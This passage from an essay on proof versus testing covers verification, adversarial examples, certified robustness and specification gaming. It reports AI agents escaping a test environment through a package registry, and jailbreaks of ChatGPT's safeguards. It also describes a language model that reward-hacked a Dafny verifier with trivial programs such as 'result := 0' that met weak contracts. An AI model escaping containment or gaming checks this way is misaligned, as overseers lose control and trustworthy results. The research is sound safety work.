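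The claim that a proof exists is again Σ₁, since one valid proof establishes it. To show that no exploit exists, a defender can therefore look for a single finite object that a machine can check. An attacker also looks for a single object, the exploit. If the checker and its logic are sound, the two cannot both succeed against the same specification and model.

The preprint connects this with Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Given any program M and an unsafe program Q, one can build a third program that simulates M and then behaves like Q if M halts. Provided the simulation does no harm itself and doesn't stop Q from doing harm afterwards, the third program is unsafe exactly when M halts. Checking whether the third program is safe would therefore reveal whether M halts, so no procedure can correctly classify every program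 as safe or unsafe.

Kang and Kim prove that, in general, an attacker's failure to break a program does not show that the program is safe, even if the attacker is brilliant and has trained on every exploit ever written. They consider a search that proposes candidates, checks each one and gives up after some computable number of attempts. Its positive answers are always right, but its negative answers must be wrong in infinitely many cases if the underlying question is undecidable. This holds however good the search is, because if there were only finitely many wrong answers, someone could correct them with a table, and the corrected search would decide an undecidable question.

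The same limit applies to the search for proofs. If an AI system fails to find a proof of safety, the program may still be safe, and a better system may later find a proof. Turing's theorem also leaves open whether any particular program has a proof, so an engineer can avoid much of the difficulty by writing programs with a proof in mind. A better system helps a great deal in practice because it finds more proofs with the same resources, but it does not make undecidable questions decidable.

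Kang and Kim acknowledge that their note rests on known results, including Turing's theorem and Alonzo Church's 1936 result that provability is undecidable. They mostly add a common framework for two events of 2026, the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's release of more than 700 mathematical manuscripts. They also concede that Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to a real machine, which has finite memory and so a finite number of states. They answer that nobody could check 2^n states for a machine with billions of bits of memory. That seems right, but it means that the case against testing real systems depends more on the impracticality of exhaustive search than on undecidability.

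Their definition of assurance is also quite severe, since a claim without a proof has no assurance at all. A program that has passed every test is, in their terms, a "lucky guesser" about the next input. This ignores the 3/n rule, which supports a sound statistical claim when the next input comes from the same source as the tests. Their description is more accurate when an attacker chooses the next input.

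Kang and Kim say that a proof moves the risk to four places: the proof checker, which might accept an invalid proof; the logical theory, which might be inconsistent; the definitions, which might not express what people mean by safety; and the match between the model and the deployed system. They think this is an improvement because many proofs can share the first three, whereas without proof each new program comes with a new claim supported only by tests. This argument is convincing for the checker and the theory, but less so for the definitions, since a sorting function and a payment system need different ones.

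Each proof needs a new check that the description it relies on matches the deployed system. In the July escape, the agents got out through a package registry, a service that supplies software to the machines in the test environment. The people who had validated the environment treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof that the environment was secure under that description would have been valid, but it would not have prevented the escape.

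### Putting the proof inside the search

Tests and proofs can also work together while the generator is still searching, as Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken showed in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2013). Their program, STOKE, takes a short piece of machine code without loops and looks for a faster piece that does the same thing. It makes random changes to the instructions and scores each result on speed and on how closely its outputs match the original's on a set of tests. It keeps changes that improve the score and some that don't, which helps the search escape dead ends.

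The tests are fast, so STOKE can try a huge number of candidates, but a candidate can pass them all and still be wrong. When a candidate passes every test, STOKE sends it to a validator, which tries to prove that it matches the original on every input. If the two differ, the validator can return an input that shows the difference. STOKE adds this counterexample to its tests and keeps searching.

Suppose the original code for the buffer index computes (i + 1) mod 8 for an unsigned 64-bit i, using a slow division, and the tests are i = 0, 3 and 5. The search finds that plain i + 1 is faster and passes all three. The validator rejects it and returns the counterexample i = 7, where the original gives 0 and the candidate gives 8. With 7 added to the tests, the search might try i + 1 with a special rule that turns 8 into 0. The validator rejects this too and returns i = 8, where the right answer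 is 1 and the candidate gives 9. Eventually the search may try keeping only the last three binary digits of i + 1. This agrees with the original on all 2^64 inputs, and the validator can prove it.

This method, known as counterexample-guided search, turns each weakness the optimizer finds into a new test. The tests guide the search but no longer decide whether a candidate is accepted, so memorizing the answers, as the fake C compiler in *SpecBench* does, is not enough.

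Unlike most software generators, STOKE had a complete specification of what the new code should do, because it started from existing code. It also handled only short, loop-free fragments, for which automatic proof is much easier. Within those limits, it is a good example of proof making a powerful search useful. Starting from unoptimized code, STOKE produced programs that matched or beat the output of leading compilers at their highest standard optimization setting.

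### The argument that proof is necessary

Some researchers argue that proof, or something close to it, will be the only adequate protection against powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that an AI system meets the specification within the model. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of including too many possible effects rather than too few.

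The strongest form of guarantee is a proof about every input. The guarantee may instead be a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm or, where even that is unavailable, an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests, first because testers may miss what others will find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safety measures within a day. They argue that this problem will probably grow as systems take on harder tasks, and that an adversary may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They also point out that a deceptive system might recognize the tests, and that the world may change in response to the system. A driverless car that has covered a million miles safely might become less safe once human drivers get used to it and drive more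 aggressively around it.

Redundancy can make testing stronger. If two redundant parts each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. But an adversary can look for an input that defeats both parts at once, and then their failures would no longer be independent.

The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good reason to want a theory of how a system works. It is weaker support for formal proof in particular, because the improvement came from engineering theory and bridges usually have to withstand weather and traffic rather than an adversary.

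In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that such systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They reason that a more intelligent system is better at finding whatever is possible, including ways past a defense that is only difficult to break, but it can't do what a proof has ruled out. They expect AI systems to write most of the proofs, and they want engineers to design software and hardware for verification from the start, so that nobody has to prove things about arbitrary programs.

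This argument is right that if the opponent searches better than the testers, a record of failed attacks is weak evidence about the next attack, and only reasoning that covers all inputs can give high confidence. However, proof may not be available for the dangers that matter most, and critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for them. Proof also isn't the only path if other protections work, such as denying an adversary access to the inputs it would need. Dalrymple and colleagues make a more defensible claim, since they allow for probabilistic guarantees and treat the three components as research problems.

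### Proofs at the scale of ordinary software

The traditional objection to proof was the amount of expert work it required. The operating system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert are both formally verified, but each took many person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that this had begun to change. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, it used Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

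The project began with existing fuzz tests, each with an entry point, a small program that passes generated inputs to part of a library. Claude turned the tests into specifications and then wrote proofs covering every permitted input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on inputs under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could never test them all.

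The proofs in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) average about 750,000 lines for each entry point. De Millo and colleagues objected in 1979 that nobody would ever read a 20,000-line verification. Nobody needs to read Claude's proofs, because the proof checker Rocq has checked them. People still need to read the specifications, but "exits without crashing" is much easier to understand than a full account of what an image decoder should do.

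The work also found bugs that fuzzing had missed for years. According to RBC-Ukraine, one was in an image decoder and required about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger. Another was a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its permitted memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the fixed programs. STOKE uses counterexamples in a similar way, but here an attempt at proof improved software that people had written.

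The guarantees are narrow. A decompressor that exits cleanly but returns the wrong file would satisfy the specification, as would one that does nothing. The proofs cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs (ones that carry all their library code), running on RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment. Because the proofs are about compiled code, the compiler doesn't have to be trusted for those programs. But most servers and phones use other processors, and the proofs don't directly apply to their machine code.

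A later experiment suggests why stating the property matters so much. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a comparison of four ways of using Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known logic bugs (violations of rules a program should follow).

| Method | Bugs found from source code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
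| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |

The remaining method, symbolic execution (running a program on algebraic symbols instead of particular values), confirmed none without the rules and two with them. The informal proofs did very well once the model knew which rule to prove, but no machine checked them, and ordinary code review did almost as well. Reasoning about the rule may therefore have mattered more than writing the reasoning as a proof. Some newer Claude models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025, so the absolute scores may be too high.

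An independent attack on software that already had proofs provides a more direct test. A programmer writing on kirancodes.me asked a Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library verified in Lean. He first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code "had no bugs". jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the outcome. In 105 million runs, the fuzzing found no memory errors in the application code. Lean's design prevents many such errors even in programs without proofs, so the theorems about lean-zip explain only part of this result. The search did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

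## Adversarial examples as a trial of both arguments

The attack on lean-zip involved one programmer and one library, but image classifiers have a much longer history of attack. Researchers have known since 2013 that a tiny change to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. Some have defended their networks with methods supported only by tests and others with methods supported by proofs, and attackers have used optimization against both.

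An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the changed image be close to the original by some measure of distance and that the classifier give it a wrong label. Two common measures are the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and someone changes only two values, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.5. All the images within a given distance of the original form a norm ball with that distance as its radius.

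An attacker with a copy of the network can compute its gradient, which shows how the network's error would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The attacker moves every value a little in the direction that increases the error, pulls the image back if it has left the ball, and repeats this, sometimes thousands of times. Random changes of the same size usually do no harm, so a tester who adds random noise will miss most of what this search finds.

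### Defences that had only passed tests

Many early defences worked by making the gradient useless. For example, a defence might pass each image through a clean-up step that has no gradient to follow. The usual attack then fails, so the classifier looks robust in tests, although the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients and found ways round it. To attack a clean-up step, they ran it normally when computing the label, but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which is nearly true. To attack defences that alter images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

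They tried this on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defenders claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but offered no proofs. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the size of change the defenders had allowed. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for four of the seven.

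This strongly supports the claim that passing a fixed set of tests means little once somebody adapts the search to the defence. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences from the same conference that had proofs, so their results don't directly compare testing with proof. One defence they tested, adversarial training, also survived. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained this way kept 47 per cent accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 in each pixel value, and the attacks did not refute the claims made for it. So a defence without a proof can be sound, but it is difficult to distinguish from one that is not.

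Researchers tried to improve the tests. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than an iterative one. They warned that the list might miss some cases, but others began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences based on random noise could obfuscate gradients without showing the signs. The field also adopted AutoAttack, a fixed collection of varied attacks that needs no tuning, which *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes as a standard for measuring robustness. Defences nevertheless continued to fail into late 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* reported breaking 12 well-known defences for language models fully or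 substantially. In January 2026, researchers were still citing the risk of stronger attacks as a reason to prefer proofs.

### How a robustness certificate works

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change of size r or less alters the label a classifier gives to a particular image. The guarantee covers every image within that distance, including those that no attack has tried.

Randomized smoothing is one way to get such a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible radius for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To label an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, labels each copy using f, and returns the most common label.

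Suppose f gives the most common label to a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same label to every image within ℓ2 distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

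The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. An attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, so f cannot behave entirely differently on the new one. Cohen and colleagues show that, among classifiers that give the first label to 90 per cent of the old cloud, the one that loses the most from the shift divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to it. For that classifier, the probability of the first label falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where d is the size of the change. A change of 0.5 therefore lowers the probability from 0.90 to about 0.61 at worst, which is still a majority. The probability reaches one half when d is 0.64, the radius in the formula.

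The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever supplied f, as with proof-carrying code. Even a backdoor in f can't change the smoothed label if the trigger is smaller than R.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, however, so the defender has to estimate it by sampling, and the 3/n rule applies. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the defender can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99997, which gives a radius of about 4σ. The method therefore combines a test with a theorem. The test is reliable because the defender draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the image, so the attacker can't interfere with the randomness. An attacker who submits many images gets many chances at a lucky error, but a modest number of extra samples compensates for this, as it does for blind selection among programs.

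### What the guarantee costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no change within a given radius would alter the label. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a classifier that labelled 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3, the figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent. These radii are small. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels each.

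Later work has improved on this slowly. At radius 2 on ImageNet, the 2019 method certified 19 per cent of images, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8 per cent with the same amount of noise. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), the best ImageNet results come from methods that use diffusion models (a type of image generator), but these take 9 to 12 times as long to run as the paper's own method.

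Smoothing leaves a small chance of error, which other methods avoid. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, limit how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose the sign of a score decides between two labels, and moving the image by a distance d changes the score by at most K × d. Then no change to the image smaller than the score's absolute value divided by K can alter the label. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a bound for the whole network, but it is usually too large for the guarantee to be useful. Hu and colleagues build their layers from operations that never increase distances, which keeps K at 1. This let them train networks with up to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier such systems had at most 32 million.

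A third group of methods guards against ℓ∞ changes. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares several of them. The table also includes a result from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Images and largest change covered | Source of the figures | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
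|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 in each value | Ladner and colleagues | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 in each value | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 distance 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 distance 1 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |
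| ImageNet, ℓ2 distance 1, by smoothing | Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% |

For comparison, the undefended networks that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018 labelled 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 78 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. A guarantee now reduces accuracy only a little when it covers very small changes to small pictures, but a lot in almost every other case. The last two rows also show that a guarantee with no chance of error still reduces accuracy much more than one that holds with high probability.

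The third row's certified accuracy of 40.4 per cent can be compared with the 47 per cent that adversarial training kept in 2018 against changes of almost the same size. The 47 per cent is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. No attack within the ball can lower the certified figure, provided the proof matches the system as it actually runs. Both figures are averages over sampled test images, so neither helps much against an attacker who can choose the starting picture.

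Proving something about a network after training is harder than designing the network to be provable. A verifier typically starts with the range of values each pixel may take and calculates, layer by layer, the range the output could have. If that range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as whether a particular unit is on or off. The number of cases can double with each split.

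In the 2026 competition, 13 tools worked on 30 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets a year earlier. The winning tool settled about 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but people chose them with today's tools in mind. The largest network had 138 million parameters and appeared in only 18 problems, while many others had fewer than a million.

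Ladner and colleagues also describe a harder trial, in which the winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six classifiers trained to be easy to certify. It ran out of time on 2,994. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, it certified 66.0 per cent of images for one network and left 6.6 per cent unsettled. For a wider version, it certified 60.3 per cent and left 14.3 per cent unsettled. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but the tool could not show this in the time allowed.

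### Attacks outside the ball

A certificate covers only changes up to a certain size, and a larger change can still be hard to see. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for smooth changes that kept a picture's colour balance, such as making some areas slightly darker. People hardly notice these changes, but they add up to a large distance because they affect so many pixels.

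The search was also meant to make the smoothed classifier certify the wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues adjusted the image until f gave the same wrong label to nearly all its noisy copies. One altered ImageNet picture received a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii on average than genuine ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, this held only at the lowest noise level, and at the highest the average was 0.64 for altered images and 1.04 for genuine ones. This may be partly because the ImageNet search tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels.

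Each of these certificates correctly guarantees that nearby images get the same label, but that label is wrong. Even a certificate with a large radius does not prove that the label is correct. Certificates can also help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses them to find the smallest adversarial changes 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks do. This is presumably because the attacker can use a certificate to rule out changes too small to alter the label.

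These results support the view that attackers who optimize will exploit whatever a proof leaves out. They also show that the proof had some effect, because the attackers had to make larger changes than it covered. This improves safety only if larger changes are harder to make or easier for a person to notice, and Ghiasi and colleagues found a kind of larger change that was neither.

### Attacks inside the ball

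Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that certifying a larger ball creates the opposite problem. A large enough ball contains images that people would label differently from the original, and the certificate guarantees that the classifier will mislabel them.

They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because it was the only dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. For each image, their automated attack searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then moved the original towards that image without leaving the ball. They also made some images by hand. An image counted as a success if more than 70 per cent of the people who saw it agreed on a new label. When each pixel value could change by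 up to 0.4, the automated attack succeeded for 37 per cent of images and the manual one for 88 per cent.

The classifier tested had a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at that radius. It agreed with people on 60 per cent of the images from the automated attack and on 12 per cent of the handmade ones, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Less robust classifiers agreed with people more often, because their answers could still change when the digit changed. Training for a faulty specification had removed correct behaviour, so the proof did harm in this case.

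No choice of radius solves this if distance doesn't match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues give an ImageNet example in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same ℓ2 distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird perfectly recognizable. A ball that excludes the pineapple also excludes some of the harmless noise. They also prove that finding a better measure is as hard as the original classification task. If a distance always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, one could label any new image perfectly by finding the nearest example whose label is known.

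This is the strongest evidence from image classifiers for the critics of proof, because the fault is in the specification, and specifications for code can be faulty in similar ways. Its practical relevance is limited for now, since a change of 0.4 is about 13 times the largest ℓ∞ change in the table above, and balls as small as the ones in the table rarely contain a picture of something else. The result also concerns a specification that matches human judgement exactly. A smaller ball can still correctly specify part of what people want, as long as nobody treats it as a complete specification.

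### Proofs about real numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result after each operation. Two programs that run the same network can get slightly different answers if they add the same numbers in a different order. Dijkstra's ALGOL machine had a similar problem.

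Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to attack a verified network. They took an image that the verifier had declared robust and dimmed it until the verifier would have rejected it if it were dimmed by a further ten-millionth. They used the verifier to find the image in the ball that came closest to changing the label, then made tiny random changes to that image until rounding errors changed the label. They tried 32 images from each of two sets on five common ways of running the network, for a total of 320 cases. They found a wrongly labelled image inside the supposedly safe ball in 82 cases, with at least one for each way of running the network.

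This attack failed against a more conservative kind of verifier, which overestimates the range of possible outputs and certified none of the dimmed images. That verifier failed, however, when the attacker could also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which a crucial unit never switches on in real arithmetic but can after rounding. The verifier certified the network as robust, yet they found adversarial inputs for all five ways of running it. A generator that produces what the verifier checks is in the same position as this attacker.

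Ordinary images would almost never fall so close to the line, so this weakness matters mainly because someone can search for images that do. It is easier to repair than the pineapple problem because arithmetic, unlike human judgement, has an exact definition. A verifier can allow for the worst possible rounding, but its proof then applies only to one way of running the network. Engineers can also restrict the network to numbers coarse enough that rounding errors disappear. Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a margin by proving robustness for a slightly larger ball gives no guarantee.

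The competition organizers were still dealing with rounding in 2026. In earlier years they had accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly, and it can overturn another tool's proof only if it also violates the property, with no tolerance, when run on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this version rounds too, so the answer in borderline cases still depends on the software.

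Verifiers can also make errors for reasons other than rounding. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. Of the 1,135 such results, 955 came from a single unfinished tool and one came from the winner. Most of the tools return only a verdict, so users have to trust the whole verifier instead of a small kernel. This is true of Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude in two months and which came second with no recorded errors. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

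### From pixel distances to richer properties

The norm ball became popular because it is easy to state. It needs only an image, a label and a maximum distance, and attackers and defenders can agree on exactly what counts as a successful attack. Few properties that people care about are as easy to state. There is no obvious distance within which every change to a medical answer or a plan of action is harmless, and an attacker has no reason to stay close to an example that the defender has already checked.

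One set of competition problems extends the method to language, to verify small classifiers that recognize, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. A verifier can then prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. But the box may leave out rewordings that nobody generated and include sentences with a different meaning. The proof also doesn't cover the far larger language model that produces the numbers.

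Proof does better where the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. The competition's oldest problems concern networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and engineers can require suitable advice across whole regions of possible encounters, without starting from a particular example. Another set of problems asks whether a controller stays within its safety limits from every state in a bounded range. These specifications are much closer to what people mean by safety than a ball of pixel values around an image, but the networks are small. The collision networks have about 13,000 parameters and the controllers at most 4,000.

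## When the optimizer turns to the specification

The argument for proof assumes that the specification rules out everything unsafe. Pixel distances failed to do this for images, and critics of proof expect most other specifications to fail too. Their reply goes as follows:

1. A sound proof shows only that a program meets its specification.
2. People rarely write down everything they want, so some programs meet the specification and are still bad.
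3. A search for accepted programs does not separate the good ones from the bad. It returns whichever are easiest to find and prove, or whichever score highest on some other measure, such as speed.
4. The bad programs are often easier to find and prove, or score higher.
5. A strong search therefore tends to return a bad program together with a valid proof.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth depends on the particular specification and search, and the evidence for it is mixed.

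### Sorting without sorting

If a sorting function's specification requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Proving this takes one line, whereas the proof for insertion sort needs an invariant, so a search that stops at the first accepted program will probably return the empty-list function.

An engineer can repair the specification by adding one requirement at a time. For each stage, the table shows a program that passes and its output for the list 3, 1, 1.

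| Requirement added | A program that passes | Output for 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| The output is as long as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every output entry occurs in the input | Repeat the first entry | 3, 3, 3 |
| Every input entry occurs in the output | Sort the distinct values, then repeat the largest to fill the list | 1, 3, 3 |
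| Each number occurs equally often in both | Sort the list | 1, 1, 3 |

By the fourth row, the wrong program has to do nearly all the work of sorting, so a search gains little by choosing it over the right one. The complete specification allows only one output for each list of numbers, but it does not limit running time or stop the program from copying the list somewhere else.

Sorting is unusually easy to specify, because two sentences can fully describe the right output. If the entries were customer records sorted by age, the engineer would also have to decide how to order customers of the same age. Nobody knows how to write an equally complete specification for a program that gives medical advice.

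### A language model trained against a verifier

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each method has a contract, in which "requires" clauses limit the inputs and "ensures" clauses state what must be true of the result. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used the verifier as a source of reward for a 7-billion-parameter language model. Tan trained the model on 618 programming tasks that already had contracts and held back another 265 for evaluation.

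A program earned a reward of 1 if it compiled and passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. To guard against obvious cheating, Tan's scoring program gave no reward if the contract in an answer differed from the original. It also rejected commands that make Dafny skip a proof or assume something false.

The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end. After accounting for partial credit, between 53 and 58 per cent of the programs passed the verifier at the peak. But when Tan read some of the answers, many were very short. One contract required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's entire program was `result := 0`. The verifier correctly accepted the program because it met the contract, but it did not solve the task.

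Another contract included a helper function that calculated the required area of a farm, and the model called it. Tan counts this as a hack too, because the model avoided writing the algorithm. That matters to someone who wants to train a better programmer, but it doesn't make the program unsafe, since the program returns exactly the area the contract requires.

The anti-cheating checks could not catch either case, because the model had left both contracts unchanged. It is unclear how much of the reward came from weak contracts. Tan bases the diagnosis on the five held-out tasks whose answers the training program logged, and describes it as diagnostic rather than exhaustive.

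Tan then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate a wider collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the written problem and leakage of the solution. Only 1,149 passed the filter, including 196 of the 677 from the same source as the original tasks. On the filtered set, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. This fits the idea that much of the earlier reward came from weak contracts. However, the filter also removed easy tasks, and Tan changed the answer format, so the comparison can't show how much the contracts mattered. A 30-billion-parameter model later solved 31.1 per cent of the held-out filtered tasks, with access to the verifier's error messages and up to four attempts.

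*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results. The model earned partial credit for each part of a proof it completed, and the list of parts was fixed in advance so that it could not earn credit by setting itself easier goals. A program that passed the verifier only because the model had altered the specification scored less than an honest but incomplete attempt, and one that assumed what it was meant to prove scored less still.

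The share of held-out tasks solved on DafnyBench, a collection of programs with human-written specifications, rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. Ma and colleagues also had a model repair real Python projects while proving its solution correct in a separate, simplified version of the program. The share of repairs that passed the projects' own tests, which the model had not seen, rose from 59.6 to 72.5 per cent. Training for proofs therefore also made the model better at the intended work, which is evidence against the claim that a search will usually settle on something bad. More than a quarter of the repairs still failed, which a proof about the simplified version could not rule out.

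### Specifications that models write

In both experiments, somebody else supplied the specification. A company that asks an agent for a new program usually doesn't have a specification, and may be tempted to let the agent write it too.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well language models turn programming problems into specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One problem is to find pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. Another problem is to find the best rectangle by a certain measure, but the model's specification required only a valid rectangle. A verifier would accept wrong programs under either specification.

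Some specification mistakes are less dangerous because they make the proof harder. For another problem, two models left out a guarantee about the input that any correctness proof would need. An engineer would notice this because the verifier would reject even a correct program. But when a specification requires too little of the output, the proof becomes easier and nobody gets a warning.

The risk grows if a model earns a reward whenever its specification passes the verifier. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for existing programs, identifies two especially easy ways to pass. The clause "ensures true" accepts any result, and "requires false" allows no inputs, so every program satisfies either one. Such a specification can earn more reward than a useful one whose proof fails, and the model may learn to write it instead. The training procedure therefore gives no reward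 for clauses like these.

The same problem affects data that models generate for testing provers. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in one such set had contracts that made the proof trivial. A language model judged each task five times, and the 67 that passed a majority vote were kept.

### Mathematical statements that came out wrong

Mathematicians have a similar problem when they translate conjectures into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems. Contributors have corrected 291 faulty translations so far. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's proving system, regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements, and the people who inspect its results mostly find mistakes in the translations.

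This would happen even if faulty statements were rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 open conjectures contain mistakes that make them easy, and that a prover can settle all of those but only 1 per cent of the rest. It will produce about 40 proofs, and three-quarters of them will be for faulty statements. If it could settle 60 per cent of the correct statements, only about 5 per cent of its proofs would be for faulty ones. Specification errors therefore do the most damage when the prover can rarely do the real task.

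*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One statement concerned the smallest number N after which a sequence repeats. To express "smallest", the translator assumed that the sequence did not repeat after any smaller number. But under Lean's definition every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the assumption was always false. Anything follows from a false assumption, so a prover could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

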